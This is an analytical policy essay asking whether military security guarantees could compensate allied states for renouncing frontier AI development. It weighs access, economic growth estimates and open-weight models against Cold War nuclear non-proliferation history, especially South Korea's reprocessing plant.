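# Why Military Security Guarantees Cannot Replace the Economic Gains of Frontier AI

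## What an ally would give up and what a guarantee offers

A security guarantee is a state's promise to defend another against attack. The United States has made such promises to its NATO partners, to Japan and to South Korea, among others. These promises rely on extended deterrence, in which the protector (the state that gives the guarantee) tries to prevent an attack on its ally by threatening to respond on the ally's behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. During the Cold War, several states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, and American protection was one reason. Some writers on AI governance would adapt that bargain to AI. In the simplest version, the protector promises defense and the ally agrees not to build frontier AI.

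Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Definitions in the policy literature often include danger as well as capability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. For economic loss, the danger matters less than the fact that the frontier moves. A state that renounces frontier AI agrees to stay some distance behind the leader, however far the leader gets, whereas a state that renounced the atomic bomb in 1970 gave up a known device.

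As of early December 2026, no treaty in force asks states to forgo frontier AI. The United Nations has produced softer measures, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on ethics, a scientific panel, a Global Dialogue that first met in Geneva in July 2026, and General Assembly resolutions on military uses. None of these stops a government from training a model, and some people are still asking for a binding limit. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) pressed for urgent international legal efforts. National leaders at the UN spoke that month of reining in the race, and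 *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their statements and asked for practical solutions.

American export controls on advanced chips are the closest thing to an enforced limit. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classes them as a largely unilateral form of non-proliferation. They deny chips to the targeted states, which promised nothing and received no guarantee in exchange.

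### Building, using and hosting

"Giving up frontier AI" can mean giving up building the models, using them, or hosting the compute (the chips and data centers that train and run them). These have very different costs.

An ally that stops training its own frontier model loses its chance at rents, the above-normal profits that come from owning something scarce, such as a leading model. It also loses its say in the product. Uppsala University (2026), presenting a memo on the choices open to mid-sized economies, lists the loss of control over design and values among the drawbacks of relying on foreign systems. Some governments sponsor models for their own languages and under their own data laws, and what they spend on these will show how much they value that control.

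How much the ally gives up also depends heavily on whether it must lose the capacity to build frontier AI or only refrain from building it. A proposal published in Lawfare calls for European "AI latency", a term borrowed from nuclear strategy, where a latent power is a state that could make a bomb fairly soon but has not. Europe would keep the people, industry and institutions needed to produce a "good enough" system quickly if foreign access failed, but would not develop a frontier system from scratch. An agreement that allowed latency would take much less from the ally than one that made it break up its laboratories, though it would also give the protector less assurance.

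Using frontier AI means having access to a model that someone else built and controls. The gain from use is user surplus, the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay. If a hospital in Osaka pays $1,000 for work that is worth $10,000 to it, the other $9,000 in value stays in Osaka, wherever the model came from. Restraint, meaning a promise not to build frontier AI, need not reduce this surplus. A promise not to *use* frontier AI would be far harsher. The Uppsala memo warns that countries that voluntarily limit adoption to avoid dependency could fall irreversibly behind, shut out of whole economic sectors and stripped of their military credibility.

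Hosting means having data centers on one's own soil, which a country can do without training anything. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, a speech at Chatham House in London, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, argued that Europe needs enough computing power to get through disrupted markets and political trouble, and added that "this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI." An ally could in principle stop building frontier AI and still host and use it, but the same chips may serve for all three. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that if the chips an economy depends on are good enough for advanced AI, a regime that restricts chips will be "difficult or impossible to construct." An ally that accepted limits on chips as proof that it was not building would have to give up some hosting, and probably some use as well.

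### Unequal and universal restraint

What an ally gives up also depends on what the protector does. Under unequal restraint, the ally stops building frontier AI while the protector continues. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is unequal in this way, since five states may keep their nuclear weapons while the other members agree to forgo them. Emery-Xu and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart, NPT+, in which a few great powers develop the technology, settle norms for its use and compensate the states they exclude. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would have the United States and its democratic allies lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which an American-led partnership builds the frontier models and restrictions on chips keep adversaries from competing. Allies would stop building alone and merge their projects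 into the joint one, in which they would have a share.

Under universal restraint, every party, including the protector, stops or limits frontier development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical treaty among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Better data and algorithms would still improve models under the cap. But Finke assumes the signatories would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, so they would still be giving up a lot.

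Doubts about offering protection in exchange for restraint apply mostly to unequal restraint. Under a universal cap, everyone ends up poorer than they might have been, but each party gains some security from the others' restraint, and the cap doesn't allow any protector to pull ahead of its allies. Under unequal restraint, the guarantee has to make the bargain worthwhile for the ally while the protector grows stronger. Eva B, introducing a paper on middle powers (advanced or sizeable economies other than the United States and China), calls this position the "Vassal's Wager": a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage.

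### The argument in steps

The case against relying on a guarantee alone is short.

1. A guarantee supplies security.
2. Nuclear weapons would have supplied an ally with security and little besides, so a guarantee could substitute for them.
3. Frontier AI supplies security and income.
4. A guarantee therefore covers only part of what an ally loses when it forgoes frontier AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues already make most of the points in this argument, though in a different order. Each step can fail for a different reason, and different cases test each one.

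Step 1 holds as long as the ally believes the promise, and protection can then be better than self-reliance. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that minor powers have accepted limits on weapons because great powers could offer them more security than the weapons would have, and because a small state that armed itself would tend to prompt its neighbors to arm too. A guarantee can even have some economic value, since a protected ally can spend less on its own forces. Japan after the Second World War is the relevant case. The harder question is whether the promise stays believable once the protector's economy has pulled far ahead. The evidence on how gaps in growth become gaps in military power bears on that question.

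Step 2 rests on how narrow the bomb was. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort transformative technologies by depth and breadth. Nuclear weapons were deep and narrow, since they changed warfare radically and few other sectors at all. Early information technology was broad and shallow: it spread across much of the economy and raised productivity only mildly. They expect frontier AI to be both deep and broad. (Hatz reports the same contrast as a standard criticism of nuclear-inspired AI proposals, and replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful result in itself.)

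Nuclear power did have economic value, but the NPT never required any state to give it up, and it offered states without weapons help with their peaceful programs. So the original bargain already had an economic clause, which was fairly easy to grant because a country could run reactors under inspection without making bombs. Only the history of individual allies can show how much of their restraint came from the guarantee itself and how much came from threats.

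That separation is much harder to make with AI. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) argues that foundation models, the large general models on which most current AI products rest, raise civilian productivity and strengthen armed forces at once, and that both uses draw on the same data, algorithms and compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states therefore have a reason to keep developing AI beyond what security requires. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a first strike, one more warhead was worth little to either, and they could agree on limits. There is no obvious point at which more income becomes worth so little. This matters a great deal for step 3, but the step would still fail if the income at stake were trivial, so the first thing to establish is how much a country that does not build frontier AI stands to gain.

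Step 4 follows from the other three, but it does not rule out a deal, because a payment that covers only part of a loss can still be enough. A country that expects an invasion might sensibly trade all its future AI profit for a reliable defender. But many of the states likely to receive such an offer are already protected by the country that would make it. A guarantee would give them nothing new, so the protector could make it count as payment only by threatening to withdraw it.

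Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states outside the club to bear significant economic costs and to protest if nobody compensates them. They suggest that security guarantees may be needed *along with* economic transfers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a stronger promise, in which a leading state commits not to develop technologies that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, with hardware to help verify its conduct. This promise has a similar weakness because it can cover only technologies that people foresee, and by the time unforeseen ones arrive, the lagging state would be at "a massive overall technological and economic disadvantage."

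The cases most relevant to step 4 are those in which governments paired economic terms with military ones: the work shares in the F-35 fighter program, the Gulf states' deals for chips and protection, and the American export packages for AI. Proposals to share AI revenue would extend this practice to restraint in AI development.

### If the ally keeps access

The strongest objection is that little income is at stake, even if nearly all of this is true. An ally that stops building frontier models but keeps buying access to them may lose very little. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI companies may capture only a small share of the value their models create. A model needs factories, physical labor, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands to produce anything, and competition between similar products lowers prices. The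 essay adds that most of those factories, workers and brands are outside the United States. If both points hold, a significant part of the surplus goes to countries that never trained a frontier model. The essay advises middle powers against trying to train one.

The objection gets stronger if the ally would have earned little by building frontier AI itself. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to developing frontier AI independently. A country in that position would not have collected the rents it renounced. It would instead give up the option described in the Uppsala memo, in which mid-sized economies pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. That option may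 be worth something, but it is hard to argue that it is worth as much as the use of AI across a whole economy.

If access is secure, a guarantee leaves a much smaller loss uncovered. The weak point is whether access is secure. Forethought's own essay says only that access "might" be sufficient, and much of it is about ways for allies to keep that access, including hosting data centers for the AI companies, buying stakes in them, making it credible that they would turn to China, and even demanding kill switches on American data centers. The first part of the reasoning could also weaken over time, because expert know-how is one of the things a model needs from outside, and the better models get at supplying it themselves, the less the people who have it can charge.

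NATO's security guarantee gave its members no claim on American AI models when the United States restricted access in 2026. On June 12, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US commerce secretary ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its latest models for "any foreign national", which included the citizens of every ally. The government had lifted the controls by early July, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to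 attend the summit partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. An ally that agreed to stop building its own frontier models would therefore need a separate promise of access and a reason to believe it.

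## What frontier AI is worth to a country that does not build it

A promise of access is worth whatever an ally can gain from models that others own. Frontier AI produces surplus for users, rents for builders, and discoveries, such as a proof or a new drug. Who gains from a discovery depends on what the discoverer does with it.

### Surplus, rents and discoveries

Economists can estimate user surplus by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give something up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered American adults who use AI chatbots money to give up every such tool for a month, with each person's offer drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. That average was $124.50 in March 2026,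 up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, it comes to about $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of American GDP. The median was about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. By July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had risen to $183 billion because more people were using the tools, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

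Consumers worldwide paid the main providers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, so users seem to keep more than nine-tenths of the value (Collis estimated about 93% for 2024). That share is probably too high, because the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses. Anthropic alone expected to take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Still, Americans get this surplus as customers, so a user in Oslo with the same chatbot at the same price should get a similar benefit.

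The rents are smaller than the excitement about AI suggests, at least for the companies that make models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that these companies have little bargaining power because their customers can switch to a competitor by changing a setting, while their own suppliers are close to monopolists. Anthropic's expected operating profit for that same quarter was about $559 million, or 5% of revenue, and competition pushes every lab to spend such profits on its next training run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on keeping its lead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

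In their account the rents go to chipmakers: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and three memory companies, two of which (SK Hynix and Samsung) are South Korean. A country that promised not to build frontier AI would therefore give up one source of AI rents but could still collect others. South Korea could promise never to train a frontier model and still profit from memory chips. An ally's pension funds could also buy shares in the American labs.

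How much an ally gains from a discovery made by AI depends on whether the discovery is published, patented or kept private. A mathematician in Warsaw can use a published proof no matter which country's model found it, and the same is true of an algorithm described in an open paper. An ally's patients can get a patented drug, but the patent holder sets the price for years. A company can also keep its best model, and whatever that model finds, to itself, which leaves the ally with nothing to buy. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) lists internal use as one of four markets that AI companies are weighing, alongside sales to businesses, consumers and governments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and it withheld the model from public release.

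### How much growth is at stake

Many estimates of AI's effect on growth come from one multiplication. Take the share of work that AI could do, the share of that work where using AI would pay, the saving in labor costs, and labor's share of all costs. The product is the rise in productivity. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), set out the inputs behind two well-known results for a ten-year period. With labor's share at 0.57, the arithmetic runs:

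- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8%

Two sets of economists using the same method produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because they disagree about how much work AI can do and how often it is worth the money.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8 points a year. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task took by another 8%. At that rate, tasks would take about 66% as long after five years as they do with current AI. The estimate also assumes that AI is always cheap enough to use, whereas Acemoglu cuts his figure by 77% to exclude tasks where it costs too much. It assumes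 that the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed and ignores knock-on effects on wages and prices.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a cautious estimate. It projects that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, with growth returning almost to its old trend once most firms have adopted the technology. It also notes that these projections rest on limited data about AI's first effects, which is a weakness if each year's models save more time than the last year's.

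Most recent central estimates are that AI will add between 0.5 and 1 percentage points to annual growth. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) puts the midpoint of the literature at 0.6 points, in a range from Acemoglu's 0.07 to about 1. It credits electrification in Europe with about 0.9 points a year and information technology with about 0.5. In its most ambitious scenario, global productivity grows by 2.7% a year instead of 0.8%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario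 of very rapid AI progress, in which they expected growth to rise far more. In March 2026, Imas judged in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised American productivity data were already showing signs of a gain from AI.

The highest figures come from models in which AI does most of the work in the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed. In the model, investment buys compute, which is used to train AI that can do more tasks and to run it as "digital workers." Part of the extra output is then reinvested in compute. The digital workforce can grow as fast as people can build chips and improve software, which is much faster than the human workforce grows, so economic growth speeds up. During the period of automation, the economy in the model grows at 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3%.

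Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They also tested the model with added frictions: investors who doubt that automation will go far, developers who capture little of the value they create, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. They do not treat these numbers as forecasts, and they call the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In the model, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about fifty times OpenAI's entire announced Stargate data center program.

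For an ally, GATE has a more basic limitation. The *GATE* paper explains that a single planner makes every investment decision for the whole world. The model has no competing companies or prices, so it cannot show how the gains would be divided between a country that builds AI and a country that buys it. Like the simple multiplication, it also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, so most of these numbers exclude scientific discovery, which may turn out to be the largest gain.

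### What the IMF expects for other countries

Cerutti and colleagues compare countries by scaling a benchmark productivity gain for each region according to its exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They then run the results through a model of world trade and investment. After ten years, in the high case, GDP is 5.4% higher in the United States, 4.7% in other advanced economies, 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the low case, the gains are about a third as large, including 1.8% for the United States and 1.5% for the EU and Switzerland.

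The calculation does not include whether a country builds frontier models. Europe trails the United States by a point because fewer of its workers are in jobs exposed to AI and because it scores lower on preparedness. A European frontier laboratory would not close that gap, except perhaps by improving skills and infrastructure. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, applies a similar method to 56 economies, based on exposure and readiness.

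The IMF's calculation includes access to AI, but Cerutti and colleagues assume full access for every advanced economy in every scenario. They tested limited access only for emerging and poor countries, where halving it lowered the gains by about one percentage point, from roughly 3% of GDP to 2%. If Europe lost the same proportion of its gain, it would be about 1.5% of GDP poorer after ten years than with full access. This is a rough extrapolation, but the loss would be larger than the whole gap between Europe and the United States in the high case.

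### Will builders go on capturing so little?

Historically, users have gained far more from innovations than innovators have. According to the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar American economy captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Their share started at about 7% and shrank over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a figure of around 3% from the same research. Nordhaus used the result to question the stock market boom of the late 1990s. The rise in "new economy" share prices was roughly what would have been justified if those companies were going to keep 90% of the value they created, and nothing in the historical record suggested that they would.

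His figure divides the gains between innovators and everyone else, but does not break them down by country. Many of the people who gained from American inventions were American. The figure is encouraging for an ally only if that ally can use AI about as well as the Americans do, an ability the IMF's preparedness index is meant to measure.

AI may also break the pattern, because it can replace workers as well as help them. Suppose an insurer in Milan pays a clerk $40,000 a year, and an American model can do the same job. If competition keeps the model's price at $4,000 a year, the insurer and its customers save $36,000, and Italy gains if the clerk's next job produces more than $4,000 of value a year. If only one company has a model good enough for the job, it might charge $35,000. Most of the clerk's former wage then goes abroad, and the clerk's next job has to produce $35,000 of value a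 year for Italy to break even.

Potlogea and Ho put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year and expect AI to capture much of it under full automation. Nobody knows how much of that would become profit and how much would become lower prices. The most extreme forecast in a table compiled by Cunningham (2025) is Korinek and Suh's, in which wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical threshold. In that world, a country that lives mainly on wages and owns little AI would do badly even if AI services were cheap.

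A lot depends on whether model makers keep competing. CNAS finds meaningful concentration among both chip companies and model companies, and thinks their investments in one another could make it worse. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to last, but say labs might pull ahead of their competitors in coding, where wide use could improve a model further, and in the extreme case where models improve themselves. The Forethought essay that gives reasons why access might be enough starts from a much darker scenario, in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States produces roughly 99% of world GDP. Nordhaus's average comes from a century in which competitors could usually copy an invention within a few years, and it is a reasonable guide to AI for as long as that stays true.

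### Adopting or owning

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to leave frontier development to others. They argue that these countries can still compete to adapt their governments and economies to AI faster and better than their rivals. Leicht gives the reasons in a separate essay. Frontier development takes capital, energy, chips, talent and revenue to pay for the next model, and the United States and China lead everyone else on all of them. The most ambitious projects elsewhere would match the computing capacity that the United States had the year before, and it will have advanced further by the time they are ready.

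Leicht worries even more about what a failed attempt does to the rest of the economy. A government that has spent heavily on a national champion will want to protect it by taxing or regulating foreign competitors and telling its own offices to buy local. Leicht's example is French civil servants, who are supposed to hold meetings on a homegrown video tool but end up using the phone instead. With AI, every firm that had to use the weaker model would be less productive.

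Leicht and Ball concede a point that supports owning models. They ask how middle powers will support their citizens when revenue moves from wages to capital and from the home economy to the countries where AI is built, and they leave the question open. The clerk in Milan illustrates the same problem. In an earlier essay, Leicht compares adopters to handloom weavers, who prospered for a while using cheap factory-made yarn and were then ruined by the power loom. Reed, summarizing an interview with Leicht, describes a default future in which countries without their own frontier models get the disruption and "little share of the value." Leicht's advice is therefore much less optimistic than it first sounds, since a country gains from adoption if it also has something that AI companies need, such as chip-making equipment, industrial data or factories that can use cheap AI to produce goods.

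Leicht's description of the model business as "low-margin, winner-takes-all" is harder to accept, because a company that had taken a whole market would not have low margins for long. Even so, an ally that promises not to build gives up little direct profit. If margins stay low, there is little to earn, and if one company wins the market, its profits could be enormous, but it would probably not be the ally's own laboratory. The ally does lose bargaining power, because a buyer with its own model can refuse a bad price.

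### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country can gain part of that bargaining position without building a model, by using open-weight models. Their trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough chips can run them. No foreign government can switch off a copy already running in an ally's data center. Open-weight models also hold prices down, because a lab that charges far more has to offer something much better. Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) for MiniMax M2.5, a widely used Chinese model, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than twenty times as much.

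Open models are a good fallback for ordinary office work, although Leicht puts them about a generation behind the frontier. By a rough calculation from the results in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes about 55 with a current frontier model and about 60 with a model one year older. The older model therefore keeps roughly 89% of the time saved, and a model two years behind keeps about 78%.

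Garicano and Saa-Requejo reach a similar conclusion from the way organizations work. A tax authority can already use existing models to find suspicious returns. Its work is slow because officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model would not change that. Leicht disagrees, pointing to fields where a small edge decides who wins. Trading firms spend heavily to save microseconds, and a bank defending itself with last year's model could face attackers who have this year's. The calculation above supports Garicano and Saa-Requejo on routine tasks, but it does not apply to such contests or to work the older model cannot do at all.

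The bigger doubt is about future supply, because a published model stays available but nobody has promised to publish the next one. American labs need revenue and have little reason to give away their best work, while Chinese companies could stop publishing once other countries had come to depend on them. Newer models also use more compute per answer, so running even a free model requires data centers. Chinese open models may also be falling further behind. A reader who had worked on an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory cited an American government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro as evidence of this in a reply to Garicano and Saa-Requejo.

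Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers pay for their own supply, a shared open-weight model that stays one or two tiers behind the frontier. They think the cost is manageable, given that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and only $12.4 billion in China. A promise not to build frontier AI could permit such a project if the agreement set the threshold for frontier AI above that model's capabilities. An ally negotiating over restraint would have good reason to insist on such a threshold.

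### When does protection stop paying for restraint?

The following example is an illustration, and all of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that a guarantee saves an ally 3% of GDP a year, because the ally would otherwise have to spend that much more on its own defense. Suppose also that restraint slows the ally's growth, so that the economy it could have had pulls ahead of its actual economy by a fixed percentage *d* each year. After *t* years, the annual loss as a share of actual GDP is

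(1 + *d*)^*t* − 1.

If *d* is 0.5%, the loss is 2.5% in year 5 and 3.04% in year 6, so from year 6 on restraint costs more each year than the guarantee saves. If *d* is 2%, the loss passes 3% in year 2. If the ally can buy access that preserves 90% of the gain, a *d* of 0.5% falls to 0.05%, and the loss takes about 60 years to pass 3%.

| Growth lost with no access | Ally keeps none of the gain | Ally keeps half | Ally keeps 90% |
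|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | year 6 | year 12 | year 60 |
| 2 points a year | year 2 | year 3 | year 15 |

The 0.5-point row is close to the World Bank's midpoint, and the 2-point row is a little above the figure in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The crossing comes three or four times sooner in the 2-point row than in the 0.5-point row. It comes at least seven times later with 90% access than with no access. An ally should therefore worry more about the terms of access than about which growth estimate is right, unless growth reaches the levels in GATE. If AI added 20 points a year, an ally that kept 90% of the gain would still lose 2 points a year, and the guarantee would stop compensating for restraint in year 2.

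The example assumes that the drag on growth never ends, which biases the comparison against the guarantee. In Penn Wharton's projection the gain levels off, and an ally on the same path that lost all of it would not be giving up 3% of GDP until after 2055. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over ten years is well below that level. Anyone who believes the cautious estimates can reasonably think that protection alone is fair compensation for the lost gains. But the example also favors the guarantee in two ways, because it ignores that the ally may already be saving the 3% under an existing alliance and that slower growth may weaken its military.

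It also treats access as certain, but the American cutoff of June 2026 showed that access can be lost. If the ally in the milder case expects to keep 90% of the gain but sees a 20% chance of permanently losing access at the start, its expected loss passes 3% in year 21 instead of year 60. If open-weight models would preserve half of the gain after a cutoff, the expected loss does not pass 3% until year 33.

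## Nuclear restraint under the American umbrella

An ally that renounced nuclear weapons did not give up the kind of economic growth that frontier AI could bring. A stored bomb adds nothing to a country's output, and building one takes money and engineers from the civilian economy. A protector could therefore hope to replace the security the ally gave up with a promise to defend it. This is the usual interpretation of the Cold War, and AI proposals modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on it.

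This reading leaves out prestige. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), a history of American alliances and nuclear proliferation, describes Japanese leaders who complained that the treaty would deny the bomb to rising powers like Japan while letting declining ones like Britain keep theirs. A security guarantee cannot supply that kind of prestige, and relying on one may reduce it. But going without it for thirty years need not make a country poorer.

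Building nuclear weapons would have put some allies' economies at risk. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) summarizes the political scientist Etel Solingen's argument that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan relied heavily on a world market led by the United States, and that the risk of losing access to it outweighed the security gain from nuclear weapons. Lanoszka doubts that this was the motive for South Korea's restraint, because a president who cared so much about exports would hardly have started a secret weapons program. In both accounts, though, the program endangered the country's growth. Allies have an economic reason to build frontier AI, whether the gain is large or small.

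### Did guarantees reduce the demand for weapons?

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many cases with a close study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. "Significantly" here means that chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, and it does not indicate how large the reduction is.

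Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) tests three kinds of commitment: alliances, foreign troops stationed on the ally's soil, and foreign nuclear weapons stationed there. The tests gave strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce the motive to proliferate, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that troops do. An alliance is the easiest of these commitments to make, but on this evidence it did little by itself. An ally may also refuse stationed nuclear weapons for fear that they will drag it into an unwanted war.

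Lanoszka reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about troops. South Korea began its nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, when American troop numbers there fell by a third while the number of American tactical nuclear weapons held steady. The two findings may be compatible, because Reiter tests for a general pattern across countries, whereas the South Koreans were reacting to a sudden cut. Starting to withdraw a garrison that has long seemed permanent can have a large effect.

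American protection often left allies interested in the bomb. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count in which 12 of 27 American clients, or 44%, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This count cannot measure what protection achieved, because protectors tend to give guarantees to countries in danger, which are also the most tempted to arm. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state is willing to build the bomb only when it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. Miller offers West Germany as a counterexample. Its leaders were interested in having their own nuclear weapons even though the country had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its territory.

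### Protection as a threat

Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) uses the West German case from 1954 to 1969 to argue that a protector may have to threaten abandonment as well as promise defense. As Miller explains the theory, an ally in a dangerous region can never be fully confident of its protector's future intentions, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb. The protector has to make it choose, by threatening to withdraw protection if the weapons program continues and promising to maintain it if the program stops. The threat works better the more the ally depends on the protector's forces.

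If Gerzhoy is right, the guarantee was not really a payment. West Germany already had American protection and kept it by complying.

Miller finds the West German history convincing but thinks the theory is unclear about how much assurance an ally needs. West German interest in the bomb revived when the Johnson administration abandoned the Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear force that NATO members would control jointly, so troops and consultation were apparently not enough. Miller also asks why an ally that could foresee such pressure would start a program at all. One possible answer is that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

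Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, a threat of abandonment ought to make it want the bomb more. Part of the answer may be that a conditional threat is less alarming than an unconditional one. In a survey in 2023 and 2024, 110 foreign policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for acquiring nuclear weapons on a five-point scale. The average was 1.9, rising to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning them outright and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening to do so unless their country spent more on defense. The conditional threat still increased support slightly, though the scenarios were hypothetical.

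Lanoszka concludes that a protector does best to leave the guarantee unchanged and use its economic and technological power over the ally. The United States had plenty of that power over South Korea.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. This shocked President Park Chung Hee, whose government had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight in Vietnam and believed this would keep the Americans in Korea. By 1972 South Korean scientists were working on a secret nuclear weapons program, Project 890. They lacked plutonium, so the government arranged to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from a French company. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, for use in new fuel or bombs.

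In the winter of 1974–75, American officials worked out what was happening. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) contains the declassified records of their attempt to stop it. When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the plant, ministers told him that it was for study and research and that Japan was doing the same. Japan was buying a much larger plant from France. South Korean nuclear scientists questioned whether the United States could bar their country from "a legitimate business aspect of nuclear power." Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw."

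American officials answered that Japan did not border North Korea. In October 1975 Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating," but his government still refused to cancel the plant.

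Washington's main leverage was the financing for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. The Export-Import Bank, the US export credit agency, was considering a $132 million loan and another $117 million in credit guarantees. Lodal and Elliott, in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a 1975 memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, described a proposal to warn the South Koreans that their reprocessing plant could jeopardize the loan. South Korea could not easily ignore such a warning. By Lanoszka's figures, imports had grown from less than 10% of its energy supply to more than 50% by the early 1970s. The country planned to use nuclear power to escape this dependence, and the United States dominated the market for both reactors and their fuel.

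On November 18, 1975, Habib and Lord recommended in *Korean Reprocessing* that Kissinger warn South Korea directly that it would lose the full $249 million. They sensed "an element of bluff" in its refusals. The memorandum specified that this approach would not threaten the political and security relationship, although American officials would stress how much the cancellation mattered to relations as a whole. Two weeks later, Kissinger decided to step up the pressure.

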